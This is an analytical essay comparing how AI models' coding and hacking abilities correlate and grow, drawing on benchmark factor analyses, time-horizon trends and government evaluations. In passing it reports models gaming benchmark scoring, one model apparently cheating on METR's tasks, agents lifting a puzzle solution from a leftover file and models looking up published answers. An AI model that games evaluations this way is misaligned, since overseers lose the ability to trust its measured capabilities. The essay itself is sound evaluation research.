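Effective dimensionality equals 1 if a single component accounts for all the variance in a set of scores, and 6 if six components have equal shares. The Open LLM Leaderboard scores open-weight models on six tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. Across 4,576 models, the six scores had an effective dimensionality of only 1.7. Two of the tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, correlated at 0.96.

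| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance in the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | 76% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, after removing release date | 19 | 5 | 77% |

In Krakauer's data, release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each test. Adjusting for it lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71, but all ten pairwise correlations stayed positive. HumanEval, the only coding test of the five, still correlated at 0.90 with GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Nineteen models are too few to rely on any single figure, but the general factor remains after the adjustment, which matches what Kearns and Zhu found with other adjustments.

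### What the first factor leaves out

Coding and hacking could also share something beyond the general factor, which would appear in the later components. Epoch AI compared the size of each component with those from random data of the same shape. The second component was borderline significant, and the ones after it looked like noise.

The second component gives positive weight to tests of multi-step computer use and office work, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It gives negative weight to tests of video and visual reasoning and to the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". Part of this pattern may come from how Epoch AI filled gaps in the table. The models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models, so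 the estimates may make the family look more uniform than it is.

Most hacking tests are also long tasks with computer tools. If Claudiness reflects skill at such tasks, Claude models might be better at hacking than their general ability suggests, and not necessarily because they are good at coding. Epoch AI's list of the largest weights on the second component includes neither a hacking test nor SWE-bench Verified, so we can't tell from it whether this is true.

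Krakauer subtracted the first component from his five tests and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence of specialised groups of skills beneath the general factor, but the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. Because the five tests have almost equal weights, what remains of a model's five scores must add up to about zero, so a model above expectation on one test has to be below it on others. If the remainders have equal variance, the average correlation between them is about −0.25.

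The pairs that stay positive despite this negative bias are more informative. After the subtraction, HumanEval correlates with GSM8K at 0.53 and with GPQA Diamond at −0.68, which suggests that writing short programs has more in common with step-by-step arithmetic than with hard science questions. Subtracting the average of a few coding and hacking scores and then correlating the remainders would introduce the same bias. With 59 tests, as in the current ECI, the bias would be only about −1/58.

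Analyses of individual questions find more structure. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) used the answers of 5,055 models to 858 questions and found three factors: quantitative reasoning, commonsense about everyday procedures, and resistance to common misconceptions. Each factor closely follows particular benchmarks; TruthfulQA, a test built around misconceptions, dominates the third. Factor analysis can only find skills that the tests measure, so it can't find a hacking factor in data without hacking tasks.

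Researchers outside Epoch AI have also rebuilt the ECI with four abilities per model instead of one. A model's score on a benchmark depends on a weighted sum of the four, minus the benchmark's difficulty, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The four abilities roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. This version predicts scores held out of the fit much better than a version with a single ability.

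SWE-bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index, a test of remote work, are among the tests that define the agentic axis, so repairing a repository groups with other kinds of long tasks. It is unclear whether hacking tests would also fall on that axis, because none of the benchmarks used to name the axes tests hacking. The axes are also fragile. The table of models and benchmarks is only 6% full, and separate runs of the fit disagreed about the axes until the researchers added assumptions. One was that a new model in a family is probably better than the last, which builds some of the shared time trend into the result.

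### Why score tables can't show the cause

Epoch AI's "deep" and "contingent" readings both explain the dominant first factor. In the simplest model, the score of model i on test j is

$$s_{ij} = \lambda_j G_i + \text{noise}$$

where λ is how strongly the test responds to G. In the deep world, G is one underlying ability. In the contingent world there are many separate abilities, but a developer with a larger budget spends more on all of them in roughly the same proportions. G is then the developer's total effort, and the equation doesn't change. A table of scores contains the s values only, so it fits both worlds equally well.

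The two worlds differ when a developer changes how it divides its investment among skills. Claudiness may be an example. Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics without extra investment there. Epoch AI counts this as evidence for the contingent world, though "not very strong" evidence. The Claudiness component is barely distinguishable from noise, and a mostly deep world could also contain small differences between developers.

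Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual benchmark and checking whether scores on it follow general ability. This is difficult because training data is secret, and also because benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract attention, so the well-known unusual benchmarks are not a fair sample. A new hacking benchmark that becomes famous because leading models fail it is a poor guide to how closely hacking follows general ability.

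Psychologists have argued over the same question about people for more than a century. Krakauer recounts that Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and attributed this to a single general intelligence. Godfrey Thomson objected that tests would also correlate if each drew on an overlapping sample of many small processes. Spearman's account corresponds to the deep world, while Thomson's is closer to the idea that coding and hacking tests share content. The first component typically explains 40–60% of the variance in human test data, less than in most of the studies of AI models, and this has not settled the dispute.

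### A correlation that changes sign

The general factor also depends on which models are in the table. Sha and Zhao compared MATH, a test of competition mathematics, with MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories. The two correlate at about +0.5 across the whole leaderboard, but at −0.64 among the 188 models with public scores for each subtask. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in a whole population reverses within part of it.

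| Models | Number | Rank correlation of MATH and MuSR |
|---|---|---|
| Whole leaderboard | 4,576 | about +0.50 |
| Whole leaderboard, adjusted for model size | 3,502 | +0.32 |
| Subset | 188 | −0.64 |
| Subset, adjusted for model size | 188 | −0.63 |
| Subset, 14–35 billion parameters | 111 | −0.68 |
| Subset, over 35 billion parameters | 50 | −0.30 |

Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to model size, since larger models do better on both tests and the subset has a different mix of sizes. Their figures only partly support this, because adjusting for size lowers the correlation on the whole leaderboard but leaves it positive, and hardly changes it in the subset. They suggest that selection or training styles also contribute. The subset over-represents well-known models, and if some of their developers trained hard on mathematics at the expense of other skills, the two scores would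 move in opposite directions there.

Neither test involves coding or hacking, so the negative correlation is not evidence about how those two skills relate. But it makes a high correlation across a large, varied set of models less reassuring. A government institute deciding which models to put through expensive hacking tests usually chooses among a few well-known, recent ones, and the relationship between coding and hacking scores may be quite different among those than across thousands of models of all sizes.

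A reversal would also make any single score that combines the two skills a poor measure of at least one of them. Sha and Zhao prove that if two tests correlate at ρ, no weighted average with positive weights can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. For ρ = 0.68 the limit is 0.92, so an average of the two scores would represent both well. For MATH and MuSR in the subset, the limit is 0.42.

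### How few hacking tests these tables contain

The ECI combines benchmarks by comparing their difficulty wherever the same models have taken several of them. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index gives 41 benchmarks, but the index has since grown, and *Included benchmarks* lists 59, with scores for 264 models. Only two of the 59, Cybench and ExploitBench, appear from their names to be hacking tests. Several others test coding, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0, Aider Polyglot and MirrorCode.

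The two hacking tests probably have little influence on the index. Epoch AI takes Cybench scores from developers' reports, so developers decide which models have one. The newest models have reached 100% on Cybench. Epoch AI says that the general pool "contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks", and it added 34 more for its separate Cyber ECI.

The general ECI contains so little about hacking that researchers can use it to predict hacking scores without circularity, whereas using it to predict coding scores would be partly circular. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that highly specialised models may receive low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own field, which would apply to a model trained narrowly for hacking.

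Sha and Zhao's survey is even more lopsided. Of its 22 benchmarks, 11 are coding tests and none is a hacking test. It also shows that coding tests differ a good deal. BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, has an effective dimensionality of about 29, while SWE-bench Verified has one of about 8. Both figures are upper bounds, and further checks suggest only eight or nine real dimensions for BigCodeBench. Still, a hacking benchmark could correlate well with one coding test and poorly with another.

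The best-known early study with a result on cyber security is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), whose title refers to presenting gains in general capability as progress in safety. It used the first principal component (70.8% of the variance) of 26 chat models' results on 12 general benchmarks as a capability score, and correlated a range of safety benchmarks with that score. One of these was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks.

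Ren and colleagues found that knowledge of cyber security, measured by the cyber part of WMDP, correlated with general capability at 0.86 (reported as −0.86 because they scored more knowledge as less safe). The correlations for knowledge of biological and chemical weapons were similar, at 0.88 and 0.81. The 12 general benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average, and a thirteenth test of the same kind would correlate with their average at about 0.81. The cyber questions were therefore much like one more test of general knowledge. They also correlated at 0.86 with the amount of computing power used in training, across models that ranged from very small to fairly large.

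This result provides little evidence about coding and hacking, because none of the 12 benchmarks tests coding, and answering questions about cyber attacks is different from carrying them out. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which combines knowledge questions with CTF tasks and cyber ranges, finds that knowledge of cyber security "does not imply attack and defense abilities".

A brief search found no published correlation coefficient between a hacking benchmark and a coding benchmark, although one may exist. The closest result is from *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), which tested models on small, automatically generated exploit puzzles in C, Python, JavaScript and SQL, and remarked that models with high general coding ability, such as GPT-4, Llama 3 70B-Instruct and CodeLlama-70b, did best. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B-Instruct were also among the strongest models overall at the time, so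 their results don't show whether coding ability or general ability made the difference. CodeLlama-70b is more informative because Meta had specialised it for code. But scores were low throughout, and most models scored zero on the puzzles that required overflowing a program's memory buffer, which left little variation to correlate with coding scores.

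## Task-length trends in cyber and in software

Unlike correlations, time horizons show how fast each skill improves, because they express both coding and hacking ability in hours of skilled human work. Researchers have fitted horizons to both kinds of task, and both horizons have grown roughly exponentially.

### Fitting a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI models can do without human help, introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It describes its current practice in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that it updates with new models.

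To measure how long tasks are, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, to attempt each task with the same instructions as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates.

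METR then runs each model six times on every task. Reviewers check for runs in which the model gamed the scoring, and rescore them.

The next step is a curve for each model. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. It is the logistic curve described earlier, with the human time standing in for difficulty:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\log_2 h \,-\, \log_2 t)}}$$

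Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and a is the slope of the curve. Fitting finds the values of h and a that best match the model's successes and failures.

Suppose the fit gives h = 2 hours and a = 0.7. The model then has an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a human 30 minutes, so its 80% horizon is about 30 minutes. Its chance of completing 8-hour tasks is 20%. If the curve were flatter, with a = 0.4, the 50% horizon would still be 2 hours but the 80% horizon would be only 11 minutes.

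The curve is an average over tasks, and individual tasks can be far from it. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and gets mixed results on the rest.

The last step turns the horizons into a trend. Researchers take the most capable models of each period and fit a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons against release date:

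$$\log_2 h = c + \frac{T}{D}$$

T is the release date and D is the doubling time, both in months. The horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) each year. METR found that an exponential trend fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

If *a* is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both have the same doubling time. METR finds very similar trends at the two success rates.

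### AISI's cyber time horizon

AISI applied the method to its "narrow cyber suite" of self-contained tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and attacking websites. Human experts made timed attempts at over a third of the tasks, and AISI relies on expert time estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports horizons at 80% success, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task to keep models comparable over time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon was 16 minutes.

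In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. A one-hour horizon would grow to 2.8 hours in a year at the old rate and 5.9 hours at the new one.

AISI recalculated the doubling time with each model left out in turn, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that the result doesn't depend heavily on any one model, but the range is not a confidence interval. The check can't reveal an error that affects all the models together, such as a wrong human time for one of the longest tasks.

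Those long tasks are the weakest part of the suite. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few timed human attempts on any of the six. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth too once AISI removed the token cap. With so few failures, the results give a lower bound on the time horizon but no useful upper bound. AISI can therefore tell that both models are well above the 4.7-month trend, but not how far above. In May 2026 it could not tell whether these results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

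AISI fitted METR's software data in the same way, at 80% success and starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in late 2024. The doubling time was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. AISI describes its cyber estimate as close to these figures.

Neither series has gone much further since. As of August 2026, METR's latest addition was an early version of Mythos Preview, added in May with a warning that METR can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, that model's horizon was "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. In June METR said it could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Metavert discusses this as a case of a model cheating. An October paper on the economics of AI research, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*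 (2026), still relied on METR's January doubling times.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from December, reports that two OpenAI models solved its hardest cyber range in every completed run. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as seeing "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down". But AISI based its time horizons on the narrow tasks, not the ranges, so this result doesn't extend the curve.

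### The Lyptus study and its 2025 precursor

The other main source of task-length horizons in cyber is Peters (2025), *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, which began as a hobby project. Peters combined 552 tasks from five benchmarks, ranging from terminal commands that take an expert a second to the hardest Cybench puzzles. He ran nine models, from GPT-2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used seven of them for the trend. The horizon doubled about every five months, and the best models had a 50% horizon of about 6 minutes.

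Peters acknowledged several weaknesses. Each model had one attempt per task and at most 25 tool calls. Only Cybench came with real human completion times. Peters, a software engineer and not a security professional, estimated most of the others with help from an AI model. The small model o4-mini did slightly better than OpenAI's larger o3, which he attributed to chance. Models also searched the web for published solutions until he restricted their network access.

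*Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, November 2025) announced a larger version with Jack Payne. They planned to add tasks built on real vulnerabilities, run each model several times and pay a security expert to estimate task times. Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published the resulting study in 2026. It covers 291 tasks from seven benchmarks and 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.3 Codex. Ten offensive security professionals calibrated the time estimates.

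Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that Lyptus found a task-horizon doubling time of 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024. With a budget of two million tokens per task, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 3.2 hours, both above the two trend lines. The open-weight model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the best closed models, which equals one doubling at the post-2024 rate.

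Token budgets affect these figures substantially. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with ten million tokens. The higher figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the study takes a human 6.8 hours, according to an unsigned summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*.

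The same summary gives the range of human times for each benchmark, which makes it possible to compare the two studies. They used five benchmarks in common but assigned them very different times:

| Benchmark | Human times in Peters (2025) | Human times in Lyptus (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (short terminal commands) | 1 s to 30 s | 5 s to 5.6 min |
| NL2Bash (terminal commands) | 4 s to 4 min | 9.5 s to 18.3 min |
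| InterCode-CTF (beginners' puzzles) | 10 s to 10 min | 4.5 min to 41.3 min |
| NYU CTF (university competitions) | 2 min to 6 h | 35.4 min to 6.8 h |
| Cybench (professional competitions) | 2 min to 25 h | 37.4 min to 6.3 h |

Part of the difference may come from Lyptus using fewer tasks, but the human times for the shortest puzzles in each CTF set became many times longer. Longer human times for the same tasks give longer horizons for the same performance.

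The best models' task length rose from 6 minutes in April 2025 to about 3 hours in February 2026, a factor of 31. One doubling every 5.7 months would give a factor of 3.4 over those ten months. Some of the remaining factor of nine may be real acceleration, but the more generous budget and the new human times probably account for much of it.

The human times also affect the estimated growth rate since 2019. A line that doubles every five months and reaches 6 minutes in April 2025 implies a horizon of about 0.04 seconds for GPT-2. That is shorter than any task in Peters's suite, so the early end of his trend was an extrapolation. Lyptus puts GPT-2 at 30 seconds. Raising the earliest point this much flattens the line, which probably explains much of why the estimated doubling time since 2019 rose from about 5 months to 9.8.

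### The doubling times side by side

METR's own doubling times come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which introduced a larger task suite. The table below converts all the doubling times into yearly growth.

| Source | Tasks | Success rate | Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Cyber | 50% | 2019 to mid-2025 | about 5 months | 5.3× |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | up to late 2025 | 8 months | 2.8× |
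| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9× |
| Lyptus | Cyber | 50% | since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3× |
| Lyptus | Cyber | 50% | since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| METR | Software | 50% | since 2019 | 6.5 months (196.5 days) | 3.6× |
| METR | Software | 50% | since 2023 | 4.3 months (130.8 days) | 6.9× |
| METR | Software | 50% | since 2024 | 2.9 months (88.6 days) | 17× |
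| AISI, from METR's data | Software | 80% | since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2× |

A fair comparison of growth rates needs the same success rate and starting date. AISI uses the same ones for cyber and software, and its estimates are close, at 5.9× a year for cyber and 7.2× for software. When AISI leaves out one model at a time, its cyber estimate ranges from 5.3× to 7.6×, which includes the software figure. If the gap were real, the ratio of software horizons to cyber horizons would grow by about 50% in two years.

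Lyptus and METR also used the same success rate and starting dates, but the growth rates they found differ much more. Since 2019, the cyber horizon has grown 2.3× a year and the software horizon 3.6×. Since 2024, they have grown 4.3× and 17× a year. By these estimates, hacking ability is growing far more slowly than software ability.

The 17× figure is the least reliable in the table. METR gives no confidence interval for it, and in March 2026 METR corrected a fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. AISI's analysis of METR's data, which includes later models and starts a little later, gives less than half that growth. Lyptus's fixed token budget may also hold back the newest models, and its researchers think they are underestimating the rate of progress. Even so, the cyber trend is slower than the software trend in every matched pair, slightly in AISI's comparison and much more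 in Lyptus's.

The choice of tasks alone can shift a doubling time by more than the gap between AISI's two figures. When METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and revised 53, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. One version of GPT-4 had a 57% shorter horizon on the new suite, while GPT-5's was 55% longer. The 95% interval for the new doubling time is 107 to 161 days, or 3.5 to 5.3 months, which includes AISI's cyber estimate of 4.7 months but not Lyptus's 5.7 months.

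The two sets of tasks also overlap, because METR's "software" horizon is based on cybersecurity tasks as well as software engineering and machine learning ones. This would make the trends look more alike than if METR used only coding tasks.

### Why horizon lengths don't compare across suites

METR's and AISI's horizons are not directly comparable, because METR's figure is for 50% success and AISI's is for 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes on METR's original suite and 16 minutes on AISI's, but this gap doesn't by itself show that the model is better at coding than at hacking. If the slope from the earlier example (a = 0.7) held for Sonnet 4.5, its 80% horizon on METR's tasks would be about 31 minutes. Using the lower end of METR's confidence interval, 59 minutes, would give 15 minutes, about the same as AISI's figure.

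Time horizons depend as much on whose times are used as on the success rate. Peters's 6-minute cyber horizon in 2025 was about a tenth of METR's software horizon at the time. One explanation he offers is that he based his estimates on the times of elite competition teams, which are probably much faster than the professionals METR hires. METR says its times likely overestimate how long experts need, because its contractors come to each task with little context. If the people timed on one suite work five times as fast as those timed on another, every horizon on the first suite will be a fifth as long for the same models.

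An AI agent's time horizon depends on which humans it is compared with. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes an AI track in a March 2025 hacking contest with 8,129 registered human teams, where the best AI agent finished in the top 10%. The researchers calculated a 50% horizon from the results, using the top 1% of human teams as the yardstick. An average team needs longer for the same puzzles, so the same agents would have had a longer horizon if measured against one.

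Some of the tenfold gap may also be real. Peters points out that a single wrong step can break an attack without a useful error message, while a programmer can usually see what failed and try again. Kwa writes in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. METR found that horizons were similar in mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter on computer tasks that depend on vision.

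If estimators double the human completion time of every task, every time horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. If they overestimate only the long tasks, the horizons of recent models lengthen but those of older models don't, so growth looks faster than it is. METR has timed human attempts for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more, and AISI has few timed attempts for its six such tasks. Both trends since 2024 depend heavily on these long tasks.

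### Equal growth with different leaders

Even if the two doubling times were identical, coding scores might still predict a particular model's hacking ability poorly. A doubling time describes how fast the longest time horizon grows, and the model with the longest horizon may come from a different developer in each field. In the invented example below, developers A and B each release a model every six months.

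| Release | A, coding | B, coding | A, hacking | B, hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1 h | 30 min | 15 min | 30 min |
| July 2025 | 2 h | 1 h | 30 min | 1 h |
| January 2026 | 4 h | 2 h | 1 h | 2 h |
| July 2026 | 8 h | 4 h | 2 h | 4 h |

The longest horizon doubles every six months in both coding and hacking, but A always leads in coding and B in hacking. Across all eight models, the logarithms of the two horizons have a correlation of 0.67 because later models are better at both. Subtracting the trend over release dates changes the correlation to −1.

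METR reports similar exponential trends in other domains, including ones with much shorter horizons. Similar growth in hacking and coding is therefore weak evidence of a special link between them. Peters thinks both trends probably have the same industry-wide causes, such as larger models, better training and more computing time per answer.

Comparing individual models would help show whether one that is above the trend in software is usually above it in cyber as well. METR publishes a horizon for each model it measures. AISI shows its cyber horizons on a chart and gives a figure in the text only for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Published summaries of the Lyptus study give horizons for just three of its 15 models: GPT-2, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. A newsletter by Doroshenko adds success rates on two of the benchmarks, but the best models score 100% on both, so these rates are little help in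 estimating the models' horizons. The comparison still needs the horizons and error ranges of the other twelve Lyptus models, which other researchers could calculate by refitting the curves to the data Lyptus has put on GitHub.

In Peters's study, release date accounted for 94% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. If METR's horizons follow release date as closely, that alone would give the two series a raw correlation of about 0.94.

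The correlation after controlling for release date would be more informative but very uncertain. At least nine models appear in both series: GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. By Fisher's formula, a residual correlation of 0.5 from nine models would have a 95% interval from −0.32 to 0.89. The three oldest models can barely attempt the longer tasks in either suite, and excluding them would widen the interval to between −0.68 and 0.96.

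Measurement error would also lower the figure. Kwa puts the usual error in a METR horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and somewhat less for comparisons between models. If we read that as a 95% interval, the error has a standard deviation of about half a doubling. If real departures from the trend are about that large too, and the cyber horizons have similar errors, the residuals would correlate at only about 0.5 even if the two suites measured exactly the same skill.

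## Government institutes that test the same models in both areas

METR, AISI and Lyptus each measured time horizons with their own tasks, human experts and token limits, so some of the difference between software and cyber trends may come from the evaluation methods instead of the models. AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States avoid part of this problem by each running both cyber and software tests on the same models.

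Scores collected from many sources reflect both the models' abilities and the conditions of each test. Random differences in budgets and scaffolds add noise and weaken the correlation between coding and hacking scores. But a company that gives its own models generous budgets on every test raises both scores, which strengthens the correlation. A single evaluator can hold these conditions fixed. CAISI runs most of its agentic tests with the same token budget for every model and the same simple agent from Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software.

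A single evaluator can also choose its tests before seeing the results, as CAISI did when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, then eight months old.

Running the tests also lets an evaluator see how models reach their answers, which a published score doesn't show. CAISI discovered that agents had taken the solution to one Cybench puzzle from a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident.

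But a single evaluator's mistakes can affect both kinds of test. CAISI runs open-weight models on its own servers, and a wrong setting there could lower a model's coding and hacking scores together, which would look like a link between the skills. CAISI guards against this by checking that it can reproduce some of the developer's published results, such as the score on GPQA Diamond.

### AISI's cyber and software results side by side

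AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of tests on more than 30 models. It includes a set of cyber tasks and a set of software tasks, which AISI uses to study how well models work without human help.

| | Cyber tasks | Software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | apprentice level (1–3 years' experience) | at least an hour for a human expert |
| Best models, late 2023 | under 9% | under 5% |
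| Best models, 2025 | 50% | over 40% |

Scores this far apart are easier to compare as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds rose at least tenfold on the cyber tasks, from under 0.1 to 1, and at least twelvefold on the software tasks, from under 0.053 to over 0.66. The two gains are similar in size, although both depend on the difficulty levels AISI chose.

Other scores in the same report rose just as steeply. On tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to new computers, the best result went from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. But AISI found that general ability, measured by GPQA scores, accounted for only about 10% of the variance in how well models resisted attacks on their safeguards.

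Each of AISI's two curves follows only the highest score so far, and AISI deliberately doesn't name the models, so the curves can't show whether the same developer leads in both areas.

### How CAISI compares GLM-5.2 with older models

CAISI names the models it tests and gives scores for each. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) in overall ability and to Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) in cyber ability.

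To make such comparisons, CAISI uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. The chance that a model solves a task follows the logistic curve from earlier, but with the difficulty of that one task in place of the difficulty of the whole test. The method gives credit for solving hard tasks, and it can place two models on one scale even if they haven't taken all the same tests.

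CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, that model scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 would be expected to solve it 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 93% of the time.

We can learn little from CAISI's overall score about how coding relates to hacking, because it combines every domain into one number. In the DeepSeek assessment, CAISI gave equal weight to five domains, including mathematics and abstract puzzles. CAISI fits a separate cyber scale but hasn't published one for software, so we have to look at the individual software tests.

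One of them is PortBench, CAISI's private porting test, which CAISI scores by the percentage of hidden test cases that the rebuilt tool passes. The main cyber tests are ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult puzzles from a training platform developed by Arizona State University. CAISI had already tested Opus 4.6 on three of the tests it used for GLM-5.2, with the same token budgets:

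| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive (cyber) | 39% | 46% | 7 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75% | 79% | 4 points |
| PortBench (software) | 42% | 60% | 18 points |

The gaps on the first two tests are within about two standard errors, so they may be partly due to chance. The PortBench gap is much larger, and CAISI describes GLM-5.2 as significantly less capable than Opus 4.6 on that test. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding.

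GLM-5.2 roughly matches Opus 4.6 at hacking but not at porting software. The simplest explanation is that GLM-5.2 is relatively stronger at hacking than at coding. But PortBench, the porting test, is the only private test of the three. CTF-Archive and ExploitBench are public, so GLM-5.2 may score higher on them because its training data included their tasks or solutions, as may also be true of SWE-bench Verified. If so, the gap reflects GLM-5.2's familiarity with the public tests rather than a difference between its hacking and coding abilities.

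AISI's results count against that explanation, because AISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on its own cyber tasks, and it doesn't publish the details of its high-risk tests. Another possibility is that GLM-5.2 falls further behind on longer work. Rebuilding a whole tool probably takes more sustained effort than solving a puzzle, and the model also did worse on AISI's long cyber ranges than on its short tasks.

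### A rank correlation from five models

CAISI's table for GLM-5.2 has five models with scores on CTF-Archive and both software tests. The ranks are in brackets.

| Model | CTF-Archive | PortBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% (1) | 78.0% (2) | 81.0% (3) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6% (2) | 80.1% (1) | 89.6% (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4% (3) | 60.7% (3) | 87.1% (2) |
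| GLM-5.2 | 39.3% (4) | 41.7% (5) | 75.3% (4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% (5) | 43.8% (4) | 73.6% (5) |

Between CTF-Archive and PortBench, four models differ by one rank and one model has the same rank. The squared differences add up to 4, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

GPT-5.5's rank differs by two places between CTF-Archive and SWE-bench Verified, and the two Claude models' ranks differ by one place each. The squared differences add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so ρ is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

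Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, all equally likely if the tests are unrelated. Eight of these orders give a correlation of 0.8 or more, and another eight give −0.8 or less, so the two-sided p-value for a correlation of 0.8 is 16/120, or about 0.13. For a correlation of 0.7 it is 28/120, or about 0.23. Neither meets the usual threshold of 0.05, which five models can meet only if the two orders are identical or exactly reversed.

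The five models all came out in the first half of 2026, so release dates can't account for much of the correlation. However, the three closed American models in the table all beat the two open-weight Chinese ones on all three tests. If that were the only pattern and the order within each group were random, the rank correlation would still average 0.75, which is between the two observed values. The results therefore show that the American models are ahead in both skills, but they don't show that, within either group, the models that code better also hack better.

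CTF-Archive and PortBench rank the models in the same order except for two pairs, GPT-5.5 versus Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2 versus DeepSeek V4 Pro. On PortBench, the gap within each pair is 2.1 points, with a standard error of about 3.6 points for the first pair and 7 for the second. Both gaps are smaller than their standard errors, so the two tests might rank the models identically without measurement error.

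The difference in rankings between CTF-Archive and SWE-bench Verified is harder to dismiss. GPT-5.5 scores 22 points higher than Opus 4.8 on CTF-Archive but 6 points lower on SWE-bench Verified, and both differences are more than twice their standard errors. On PortBench, however, GPT-5.5 scores 17 points higher. The two software tests therefore rank these models differently, and their correlation with each other is only 0.8, no higher than PortBench's correlation with the cyber test.

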